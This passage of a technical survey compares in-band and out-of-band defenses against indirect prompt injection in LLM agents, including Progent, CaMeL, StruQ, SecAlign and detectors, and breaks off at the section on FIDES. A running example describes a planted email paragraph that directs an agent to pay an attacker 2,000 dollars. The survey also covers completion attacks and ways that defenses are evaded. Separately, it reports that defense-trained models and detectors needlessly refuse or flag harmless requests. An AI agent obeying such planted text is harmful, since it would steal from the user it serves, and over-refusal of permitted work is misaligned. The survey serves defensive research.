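# Prompt-injection defenses for LLM agents: enforcement outside the model compared with defenses inside its channel

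## Indirect prompt injection and the two places to stop it

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with access to tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a file, post a message or move money. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software outside the model runs the function and returns the result as more text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this arrangement by putting instructions into text that the model will read, and the model acts on them as if they came from its user.

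To stop an indirect prompt injection, a developer can try to get the model to recognize or ignore the planted instructions, or can leave the model unchanged and control which of its tool calls take effect. Much recent work takes the second approach, but researchers have only begun to test how well it holds up against an attacker who knows the defense.

### The agent loop and its weak point

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the agent loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch documents from a database, and may reason in writing about what to do next. It generates a tool call, which the surrounding software executes. The result then joins the model's context (the running text it uses to produce its next output), and the cycle repeats.

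Agents are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection because instructions and data end up in the same context. A conventional program can take commands through one input and data through another. An agent's developer can put separators between the user's request and the contents of a web page, but the model still processes both as one sequence, and nothing forces it to treat the page only as data.

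In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker with no access to an application can steer it by planting text where it will look, such as on a web page, in a code repository or in an email to the victim. They named this indirect prompt injection. Until then, most people had pictured prompt injection as something a user types into a chatbot, which is now known as direct injection. The paper demonstrated the indirect attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and listed assistants that read and send mail among the likely targets.

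Jailbreaking is a different problem from prompt injection, although the techniques overlap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as the user working against the model's designer, usually to extract harmful content, and a prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. The harm from a prompt injection is a leaked file, a deleted record or an unauthorized message.

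### An invoice with an extra paragraph

Suppose an assistant has one tool that reads mail and another that sends money, and its user asks it to pay the invoice that Marsh Plumbing sent this week. The assistant calls the mail tool and gets back a message with a genuine invoice for 480 dollars and the plumber's account number. An attacker who has broken into the plumber's mail account has added a paragraph addressed to any AI assistant reading the message. It claims that the bank requires a verification transfer of 2,000 dollars to a different account before the invoice can be paid. If the model treats this as part of the job, its next tool call sends the attacker 2,000 dollars. The attacker hasn't broken into the bank or the assistant, and the transfer looks ordinary to the bank.

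The assistant has to read the mail because the amount and the account number appear nowhere else. A rule that the recipient must come from the user's own words would block both the theft and the legitimate payment. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) uses nearly the same case, a request to pay a bill from a given sender, to argue that such rigid rules are too restrictive for general use.

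The attacker can also change the account number on the invoice without planting any instructions. The assistant then makes one payment of the expected amount to the wrong party. If the policy (the rules for which tool calls may run, and with which arguments) allows one payment per invoice to the account printed on it, the theft breaks no rule. This is a policy-compliant attack, meaning it reaches its goal using only actions the policy permits.

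### In-band and out-of-band

The terms "in-band" and "out-of-band" come from telephony. Telephone networks once carried control tones on the same channel as callers' voices, so callers could forge the tones. The industry eventually moved signaling to a separate channel. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to agents in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They are affiliated with LaunchSafe, a company whose own security tools use the out-of-band approach. They define in-band defenses as those "operating on or inside the model and channel under attack", such as input classifiers, guard models, special prompts and security fine-tuning. Out-of-band defenses put a deterministic layer between the model and the world to control which actions go ahead.

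Some systems fall between these descriptions, so the terms need more precise definitions. A defense is in-band if a model makes the decision by reading the attacker's text, whether the defense uses prompting, training or detection. A defense is out-of-band if a mechanism outside the model's text channel permits or blocks each tool call, whatever the model proposes. The strictest such mechanism is a reference monitor, a concept from 1970s computer security. It checks every action against a policy, resists tampering and is small enough to verify.

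Two questions sort the cases. Does the defense act on text or on actions? And can the attacker's text influence its verdict?

Existing taxonomies mostly classify defenses by whether they work on text or on actions. Wang and colleagues place 18 of 41 defense papers at the text level, 7 at the model level and 16 at the execution level, and Xiang and colleagues use a similar three-way split. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) separates defenses that change what the LLM reasons over from those that constrain what the agent is about to execute. None of these schemes shows whether an attacker can influence the defense's decision. For example, Wang and colleagues classify AgentArmor as an execution-level defense because it blocks actions that violate its rules. But according to Xiang and colleagues, it traces how data flowed into an action with an LLM that reads raw tool output, so the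 attacker can write to that LLM's input.

| Defense | Acts on | Can the attacker's text influence the verdict? | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model reading tool output | Text | Yes, directly | In-band |
| Model judging proposed tool calls | Actions | Yes if it reads tool output; otherwise only through the calls themselves | Hybrid |
| Fixed rules written by a model | Actions | Only if the model writes or revises them after reading untrusted content | Out-of-band or hybrid |
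| Human approval | Actions | Yes, through what the person sees on the screen | Hybrid |
| Network sandbox | Connections | No | Out-of-band, but coarse |

Three of these five are hybrids at least sometimes. A hybrid's security depends on which part the attacker's words can reach.

### The hard cases

A **guard model** is a second model that checks each tool result and flags anything resembling an attack. It runs separately from the agent, but it is still a defense inside the channel because it judges the attacker's own text. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a model screening for injections is itself open to injection.

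A more rigid filter has the same problem. *ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a gate that uses a small sentence encoder to score incoming text against a fixed list of 20 attack phrases. The gate gives the same verdict on the same text whichever model drives the agent, and because it has only three possible decisions, its output carries at most log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6) of information about that text. These are advantages over a guard model that replies in free-form text. But the attacker still writes the text that the gate scores, and the paper's threat model includes an attacker who knows the phrase list. The gate is therefore an in-band defense, even though it is independent of the agent.

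Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that combines both kinds of check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans tool outputs and adds a warning to the agent's context when something looks like an attempted hijack. This probe is a guard model and is clearly in-band. A separate classifier model rules on proposed actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software strips out the tool results and the agent's commentary. An attacker can therefore reach the classifier only through the agent's tool calls, for instance through text that ends up in an argument.

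The classifier's narrow view prevents it from checking some details. In the invoice case, it would see the request to pay Marsh Plumbing and a proposed transfer to some account, but it could not check whether that account number was on the invoice. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. Xiang and colleagues favor the same general design. They think some security decisions will always need a learned model, but they would let that model read only narrow, structured records, never the raw text.

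Progent checks every tool call against symbolic rules written by an LLM. If the LLM writes them from the user's request alone, before any mail arrives, the attacker cannot influence them and the defense is out-of-band. In the configuration that Narisetty and colleagues tested, however, the LLM could also revise the rules in light of tool results. The check is still deterministic, but the planted paragraph can now influence the rules it enforces.

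Forbidding revisions would close that path but make the agent less useful. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. Nobody can list in advance the logs and source files the agent will need, because each one points to the next.

**Human approval.** A person looks at a proposed action and allows or refuses it. When the action rests on untrusted data, the approval is an endorsement, meaning that a trusted party vouches for something the policy would otherwise block. The person sits outside the model's channel but often relies on a description that the model wrote after reading the attacker's paragraph. "Bank verification transfer, 2,000 dollars" may look fine to someone in a hurry. Showing a provenance label in the dialog, which records where a piece of data came from and how far to trust it, would help.

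People also stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers completed a coding session in which one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of them caught it. Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, and the testers had none of their own code at stake, so a careful owner might well do better. Even so, it is hard to rely on habitual approval as a security boundary.

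A **network sandbox** blocks connections to any host that is not on a fixed list. The wording of an email cannot change what the sandbox blocks, so it passes the test that guard models fail. It is out-of-band but blunt, because it filters by host, regardless of what a tool call does. If the bank is on the list, payments to the plumber and to the attacker both go through. Xiang and colleagues treat sandboxing as a separate, traditional technique and focus on the problems it cannot solve.

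### What the attacker can and cannot do

People often disagree about whether a defense works because they assume different attackers. Narisetty and colleagues list the assumptions they consider standard in this literature. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted source, which may be a web page, a file, an email, a tool result, another agent's output or stored memory. The attacker also knows how the system works, including its defense, and can revise the attack after failures, but does not control the model's weights or the enforcement layer. The system prompt and the user's own request are assumed to be trustworthy.

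An attacker who can't change the model's weights may still know them. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's parameters and compute gradients through them. A black-box attacker sees either the model's output scores or only the text it generates. They also assume the attacker has a lot of computing power, because they don't consider a defense secure if a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. In the invoice case, the attacker may have bought the same assistant, practiced against it for weeks and learned the payment rules, but cannot edit those rules or the software that applies them.

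The security practice of assuming a well-informed attacker goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, and this assumption separates adaptive attacks from static ones. A static attack is fixed in advance, whatever the defense under test, while in an adaptive attack someone who knows how a particular defense works designs or optimizes the attack against it. Nasr and colleagues don't consider running a stock optimization algorithm adaptive unless the attacker adjusts it to the defense. How an attacker adapts depends on the type of defense. Against a guard model, the attacker looks for wording that gets past the guard and still controls the agent. Against a monitor on tool calls, better wording helps only if it leads to a call that the policy allows, or if it can change the policy.

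The standard assumptions don't cover a user pasting the attacker's text into the request, which the system then treats as trustworthy from the start. They also concern only actions and the confidentiality of data. If the planted paragraph merely gets the assistant to tell its user that the invoice is overdue, a monitor has no tool call to block.

### AgentDojo and its numbers

Most of the figures in this field come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has working tools and a state that the tools can change. A user task is an ordinary request, and an injection task is an attacker's goal. The simulated data contains placeholders for the attack text in certain places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.

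The bank's tasks include one much like the invoice example. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one of the attacker's goals is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment. With 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, that gives

40 × 6 (workspace) + 21 × 5 (Slack) + 20 × 7 (travel) + 16 × 9 (banking) = 629 security cases.

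After each run, a deterministic function checks the state of the environment, for instance whether the money moved. The designers avoided using an LLM as the judge because an injection that can hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

Three metrics come out of this:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effect.
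- The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The attack success rate means little without a measure of utility, since a monitor that refused all payments would block legitimate payments along with the attacker's. The rate also depends on how competent the agent is. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models fail at the attacker's task as they do at other tasks. It also depends on how successes are counted, because counting a case as a success when any one of several attacks works can raise the rate but not lower it.

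Percentages from different papers may not come from the same test. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 task pairs for AgentDojo, which originally had 629. Part of the increase probably comes from *agentdojo inspect*, a modified version listed in the US government's data catalog. Its new workspace injection tasks have since been added to the main benchmark, and each one adds 40 pairs because that environment has 40 user tasks. Other studies use only part of the benchmark. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) concentrates on the banking tasks, and Narisetty and colleagues used eight user tasks from each of three environments.

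AgentDojo is designed to accept adaptive attacks. A researcher supplies a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns text for each placeholder. The attacks that came with it are mostly generic, however, and Xiang and colleagues criticize benchmarks in this area for testing only fixed payloads. They also cite a count by which just 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy along the way, which favors defenses that fix the plan and policy before the agent reads untrusted text. In 17% of the security cases, by Debenedetti and colleagues' count, the tools that the user's task requires are also enough to carry out the attack, as with the invoice, so restricting the agent to those tools offers no protection.

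## How in-band defenses work

In-band defenses are easy to add to an agent because they require only a different prompt or model and leave the agent loop unchanged. Nobody has to write a policy, which helps with open-ended tasks like debugging a crashing service. In-band defenses can also stop harmful text that a monitor on tool calls would miss, such as a false report that an invoice is overdue.

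Most of the success figures below come from the papers that proposed each defense and reflect what people believed at the time. Optimized attacks have since broken many of these defenses.

### Marking the untrusted text

The simplest defense puts symbols around the mail and tells the model never to obey anything between them. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) calls this delimiting and treats it as the weakest form of "spotlighting", the paper's name for making untrusted text look different. A stronger form, datamarking, replaces every space in the mail with an unusual character. The planted paragraph becomes something like "A^verification^transfer^is^required", and the system prompt states that text marked this way carries no instructions. Encoding goes further and converts the whole mail into a format such as base64,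 which the model has to decode.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested these defenses on 1,000 synthetic documents containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a plain warning in the prompt barely changed the attack success rate of about 60%, and delimiters roughly halved it. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% on summarization and 8% on question answering, and encoding reduced it to 0% and 1.8%.

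"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" advises against delimiters because an attacker who learns the prompt can type the closing symbol. It recommends encoding untrusted text only for the most capable models, since GPT-3.5 Turbo made decoding mistakes and did much worse at ordinary tasks when the text was encoded. Decoding one digit of a plumber's account number incorrectly would be enough to misdirect a payment.

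Marking may not work for the reason its inventors gave, which was that it gives the model a continuous signal of where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a special token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. Google's researchers found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. If so, marking gives the model little information about where text came from, and an injection with unfamiliar wording may still succeed.

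### Training the model to rank instructions

Spotlighting leaves the model unchanged. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source. The developer's system message comes first, the user's request second, and tool outputs last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if that instruction is consistent with the higher-ranked ones.

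"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes how to train a model on both conflicting and compatible instructions. For conflicts, another model is trained to write injections that confuse the target model, and these are inserted into search results. The target model then learns to give the answer it would have given without the inserted text. In the invoice case, that means paying Marsh Plumbing 480 dollars. For compatible instructions, a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" is split into pieces placed at different levels of the hierarchy, and the model learns to satisfy them all.

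Wallace and colleagues reported that training improved robustness by up to 63% on their main tests and up to 34% on attack types left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Training also worked much better than writing the same ranking into the prompt. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. They expected powerful attacks to still succeed against it.

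A real invoice from a plumber contains instructions too, such as "please pay within 14 days". Wallace and colleagues trained the model never to follow instructions in a tool output, so it doesn't have to judge which ones are legitimate. The assistant can still pay the plumber, because the user asked for the payment and the email only supplies the details. But the training would make the agent less useful to a user who asks it to carry out the setup steps in a file, because those steps are themselves instructions in a tool output. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the hierarchy into five levels and penalizes severe violations more heavily during training.

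### StruQ: separate fields for instructions and data

Databases had similar injection bugs when they received commands and users' data in a single string, and the most robust fix was to pass the two separately. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to LLMs. A front-end program takes the instruction and the data as separate fields and joins them with reserved tokens. It also deletes any text in the data that would produce those tokens, and repeats the deletion until nothing changes, since removing one copy can join the halves of another.

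This filter targets completion attacks. In the plumber's mail, the attacker would write something that looks like the end of the data field, add a fake reply such as "Invoice paid", and then open a new instruction field ordering the 2,000-dollar transfer. Without the reserved tokens, the attacker can only imitate the field boundaries.

Both fields still reach the model as one sequence, so the model has to learn to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues fine-tune it on a standard set of instructions and answers. They leave half the examples unchanged. In the other half, they add an instruction from another example to the data field, if there is one, sometimes with fake delimiters around it. The model is always trained to answer the original instruction.

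On two small open models, StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less, with almost no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Attacks using imitation delimiters, which had worked 96% of the time on the undefended models, worked about 1% of the time. But an attack that used the model's gradients to search for effective text still succeeded in 58% of cases on one model and 56% on the other. StruQ trains the model not to follow instructions in data, but the model is still able to follow them, whereas a database engine cannot execute a value passed to it as data.

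### SecAlign: preferring the right answer to the attacker's

StruQ trains the model to minimize −log p(y⁺ | x), where x is an input containing an injection and y⁺ is the answer to the real instruction. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this does only half the job. A model can produce such an enormous number of outputs that making the right answer more likely does little to make the attacker's answer, y⁻, less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers, using a method called direct preference optimization:

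loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the gap between the two answers counts.

In the invoice case, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely than its frozen copy to pay Marsh Plumbing 480 dollars and less likely to send 2,000 dollars elsewhere. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the log-probability of the bad answer then falls by 20 while that of the good answer doesn't change, the loss drops to about 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap between these two changes, so in principle it could fall even if both answers became less likely. In the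 reported runs, the good answers stayed about as likely as before, while the average log-probability of the bad ones fell to about −300, compared with −140 under StruQ.

Software generates the training pairs without human labeling. It takes two examples from a public dataset and appends the second example's instruction to the first example's data. The first example's answer becomes y⁺ and the second's becomes y⁻.

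On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the strongest attack tested succeeded 97% of the time without a defense, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. Chen and colleagues thought this suggested that LLMs secure against prompt injection might be possible. But their main test was narrow. An attack counted as successful if the model began its reply with "Hacked", and none of the 208 text-processing tasks involved an agent choosing tools.

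*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) keeps the same loss and changes the training pairs to suit agents. It varies the position of the injection and has the original model write both answers in each pair, so that training changes little besides which instruction the model follows. The trained model takes no more compute to run than the original.

### Detectors

A detector tries to catch the attack before it does harm, without changing the agent's model. One common kind is a classifier, a small model trained on examples of clean and injected text. It gives each tool result a score, and the surrounding software blocks the text or adds a warning if the score passes a threshold. It might flag the plumber's mail because an appeal to "any AI assistant reading this" resembles its training examples. A guard model built on a larger LLM often outputs only yes or no, so the threshold is implicit in the wording of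 its prompt.

A known-answer test checks mail by its effect on a model. The detector gives a model the mail and a secret word, and tells it to repeat the word and ignore everything else. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the mail has probably taken control. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector called DataSentinel that relies on such a secret. The cutoff is simple because the word either appears or doesn't. But an injection that lets the model repeat the word before doing anything else passes the test.

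Attention-based detection uses an LLM's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. Wang and colleagues describe prompt injection partly as a competition for attention, in which planted text pulls weight away from the trusted instructions. A detector can measure how much weight falls on a trusted instruction such as "pay the invoice from Marsh Plumbing" and raise an alarm when it drops below a set level. Measuring attention requires access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a model through an online interface usually don't have.

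Researchers often summarize a detector that produces scores by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random piece of harmless text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averages over every possible threshold, including many that raise too many false alarms to be practical. For example, an assistant that reads 200 messages a day and raises false alarms on 5% of them would interrupt its user about ten times daily.

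Suppose the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless messages. If the scores for harmless and injected text follow bell curves of equal width, the share of attacks caught is

Φ( √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(0.99) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For an AUC of 0.95, this comes to 50%. The detector sounds excellent and misses every second attack. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the problem is general, and it gets worse when the attacker can choose which attack to send.

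### Reasoning first, or running the task twice

Most in-band defenses check whether the text looks or behaves like an injection. He et al. think they should instead check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task. Their defense, RETA, trains the agent's model to reason about this before each tool call. The model should identify any attempt in the latest tool result to redirect it, and confirm that its planned calls follow from the user's request. The 2,000-dollar transfer fails this check because the user asked the agent only to pay the invoice.

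In RETA's training, an attacker model first generates injections and earns extra reward for strategies that earlier attacks don't cover. The defended model then trains on these attacks, and its reward depends on completing the user's task, rejecting the attacker's task and reasoning as intended.

In a pilot on AgentDojo with a small model, fine-tuning on attack examples reduced the success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%. Adding the written reasoning reduced it to 4.2%. Benign utility was 61.9% for the original model, 49.5% after plain fine-tuning and 54.6% with reasoning, so the reasoning restored some of the utility lost in plain fine-tuning.

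RETA is still an in-band defense because the model reasons after reading the planted paragraph. The invoice is also difficult for RETA, since the model has to accept the account number in the email as fact while rejecting the email's other suggestions.

MELON is closer to the boundary between the two families. It runs the agent again on the same tool results, but with the user's request replaced by a neutral prompt. If the second run also proposes the 2,000-dollar transfer, the mail must have prompted it, and MELON blocks the call. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) groups MELON with system-level defenses, which leave the underlying model unchanged. MELON compares actions, but a model that has read the attacker's text proposes them in both runs, so the attacker can influence the verdict. The second run also requires more compute, and a real invoice that asks for payment might cause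 a false alarm.

### Surface cues and needless refusals

A model can do well on these tests by learning what injections in the training data tend to look like. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for such shortcuts using only harmless inputs. In one test, they put two unrelated exam questions in a single prompt. On the MMLU benchmark, the original Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After StruQ training, it refused 90% of the time, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 62% to 5%. SecAlign raised refusals less on Llama 3, to 34%, but on Mistral it raised them from 2.3% to 89.6%. Both models still answered most of the first questions.

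This may be because StruQ and SecAlign both add the injected instruction at the end of the data during training, so a model can learn that whatever comes last is an attack. The assistant should ignore a second task at the end of an email, but it should do both tasks when a user asks it to pay the invoice and then file the email.

Li and colleagues also tested 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. An example would be a business email that says "please ignore our previous invoice". LakeraGuard, a detector, wrongly flagged 58.5% of these prompts, compared with 9.1% of ordinary safe text. They attribute jumps of this size to a single trigger word, but the two sets contain different prompts, so a fairer comparison is to remove the trigger words from the same prompts. This lowered LakeraGuard's rate only to 47.7%. The words clearly mattered for another detector, ProtectAIv2,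 whose rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8% when they were removed.

The fine-tuned models were less sensitive to these words. StruQ and SecAlign wrongly refused 12% to 16% of the trigger prompts in three of the four combinations of method and model, and none in the fourth, SecAlign on Mistral. The untuned models wrongly refused 3% to 7%.

The paper also claims that tuned models do worse on unfamiliar topics, but the evidence for this is weaker. Five of the six average accuracies behind this claim match the averages from the two-question test, so the position of the questions could explain most of the drop.

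Training a model on more attack examples doesn't necessarily make it better at resisting unfamiliar attacks. He et al. added injections from an automated attacker to a model's training data and found that most of these injections followed just two templates. The model got better at resisting attacks like those in training, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

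## How out-of-band defenses work

An out-of-band defense has to work even after the planted paragraph has led the model to propose the 2,000-dollar transfer. Many of the ideas behind these defenses date from the 1970s, when computer scientists were working out how an operating system could limit what untrusted programs do.

### Three ideas from the 1970s

James Anderson described the reference monitor in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. In an agent, it belongs between the model and the tools, where the software that runs tool calls can consult it before running them. Narisetty and colleagues use Anderson's three requirements as a checklist for finding faults. A route to the outside world that bypasses the monitor violates the requirement that the monitor check everything, and a policy written by an LLM makes the monitor harder to verify.

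Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles in 1975. Under least privilege, a program holds only the permissions its job requires, so an assistant paying one invoice can read the plumber's mail and make a payment but can't delete files. Complete mediation is Anderson's requirement that every access be checked. Under fail-safe defaults, the monitor refuses anything the policy doesn't mention.

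Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model ranks programs and data by how far they can be trusted. A program that reads data ranked below it drops to that data's level, and no program can change anything above its own level. An assistant that reads an email from outside would therefore lose the ability to move money.

Applied strictly, Biba's rule blocks both the theft and the plumber's payment, because the assistant has to read the email to learn what to pay. The only way around the rule is an endorsement by someone trusted. The systems below try to let ordinary work proceed without requiring an endorsement at every step.

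### Progent: rules for each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, rely on least privilege and don't track where data came from. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum number, a list of accepted values or a text pattern. If the plumber's account number is 55-0192, a rule for the invoice could read:

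```
allow send_money
    when recipient == "55-0192" and amount <= 480
```

When the agent proposes a tool call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed. If none holds, Progent blocks the call. It can then stop the agent or ask the user, but by default it returns an error message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so that the agent can try something else.

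Most of the protection comes from the conditions on arguments. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows why with two kinds of human approval. In the first, a user, Alice, approves the next use of a sending tool, whatever its arguments. An injected call can then send out her private data, and because that call uses up the approval, the monitor blocks Alice's own reply. In the second, Alice approves the exact arguments of her reply, so an injected call gets through only if it would send the same thing. Similarly, a rule that allows `send_money` during the invoice task without checking its arguments would let both transfers through.

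The sample rule would still let the agent pay the plumber 480 dollars twice, because it checks calls one at a time and doesn't count them.

Developers and organizations can write rules that hold for every task. Writing rules by hand for each new request would be impractical, so Progent has an LLM write and revise them.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the need for policy revisions with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires three more tools. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, which would require another tool. The legitimate need for more tools and the malicious one both reach the policy-writing LLM through tool results.

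Progent limits the damage in two ways. First, an LLM decides whether a call could justify a revision at all, and it does so without seeing the call's result. If the answer is yes, the LLM reads the result and proposes a new policy. Then an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, compares the new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

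A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. To decide, the solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. If a revision raised the limit in the sample rule from 480 to 2,000 dollars, a 500-dollar payment to the plumber would be such a call. A revision that removes one permission and adds another also counts as an expansion. Progent applies narrowings automatically but needs approval for expansions, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

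*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that, in a version of Progent without this check, malicious tool results could lead the update step to relax the rules. The solver reliably finds new permissions, but it can't tell whether the task needs them, so the protection depends on the judgment of whoever approves expansions. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of revisions in their AgentDojo runs were expansions, which would spare users many prompts. The share may well be higher in real use, because their setup allowed harmless read-only tools from the start and few AgentDojo tasks require the agent to change its plan.

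### The invoice in Progent

With the sample rule in place, Progent handles the invoice like this, if the attacker's account number is 88-7310:

| Proposed call | What Progent checks | Rule consulted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email(sender="Marsh Plumbing")` | Tool name and sender | Allow mail from this sender | Run |
| `send_money("55-0192", 480)` | Tool name, recipient and amount | Sample rule, which matches | Run |
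| `send_money("88-7310", 2000)` | Tool name, recipient and amount | Sample rule, which doesn't match | Block by default |

The sample rule is hard to put in place because the user's request to pay Marsh Plumbing's latest invoice contains neither the account number nor the amount. The LLM that writes the first policy could leave out `send_money` and add it after the assistant has read the email. A person could then compare the proposed account number with an old invoice before approving this expansion.

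Alternatively, the first policy could allow payments to anyone, and the LLM could fill in the recipient later. Nobody reviews this revision because it narrows the policy. But by then the LLM has read the planted paragraph and might fill in the attacker's account instead of the plumber's. The solver would accept either, since both narrow the policy. Progent can guarantee that permissions don't grow without approval, but it can't guarantee that an overly broad policy is narrowed to the right recipient.

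### CaMeL: a planner that never reads the email

Two of AgentDojo's designers helped create CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as a concrete version of the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed in 2023. The paper extends CaMeL's approach to groups of agents that could pass an injection to one another.

The pattern splits the agent's work between two models. The planner decides which tools to call but receives only trusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the planted paragraph takes over the quarantined model, that model can give a wrong answer but can't send money. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that the system can also force the quarantined model's answers into a fixed format, which makes it harder to hide an instruction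 in them.

CaMeL's planner works out the steps from the user's request before the agent reads any mail. For the invoice, the plan might look like this:

```
mail    = find_email(sender="Marsh Plumbing", since="this week")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model(mail, "account number and amount due")
send_money(recipient=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary deterministic software, runs the plan. The planner refers to `mail` and `invoice` by name without receiving their contents. The interpreter attaches a provenance label to each value, recording its source and who may read it, and checks the labels on a call's arguments before the tool runs. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Narisetty and colleagues explain that the word has an older meaning in computer security, an unforgeable token that grants access to an object.

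### The invoice in CaMeL

The planted paragraph contains an instruction to make a second transfer. The planner never reads that paragraph, and its plan has no line for a second transfer, so it never proposes the extra 2,000-dollar call. In Progent, the model could still propose that call, and a rule had to block it.

The one remaining call is the payment in the last line. The interpreter receives the tool's name, a recipient and an amount. The labels on both arguments trace them back to an email from Marsh Plumbing, by way of the quarantined model. The verdict depends on the policy for `send_money`:

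- If recipients must come from the user or a trusted address book, the interpreter stops the payment. The user then has to endorse the account number.
- If the policy also accepts account numbers from the sender whom the user named, the interpreter makes the payment.

The second policy is more convenient but gives the attacker another way to interfere. The planted paragraph can try to make the quarantined model return 88-7310 as the plumber's new account and 2,000 dollars as the amount due. Those values would carry the same labels as the real ones because they came from the same email. The attacker would be limited to one payment but could choose its size and destination. Requiring a fixed format doesn't help much, since a false account number can also fit the format.

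Developers have to rebuild an agent around CaMeL's planner and interpreter. The design also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to figures quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. Writing the plan first works well for the invoice, where the steps are the same whatever the email contains. It is much harder for open-ended tasks such as debugging the crashing service.

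### FIDES: labels in the agent loop

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planner chooses the next call after each tool result. To make this safe, FIDES uses information-flow control, which tracks labels through a computation and blocks flows that the policy forbids.

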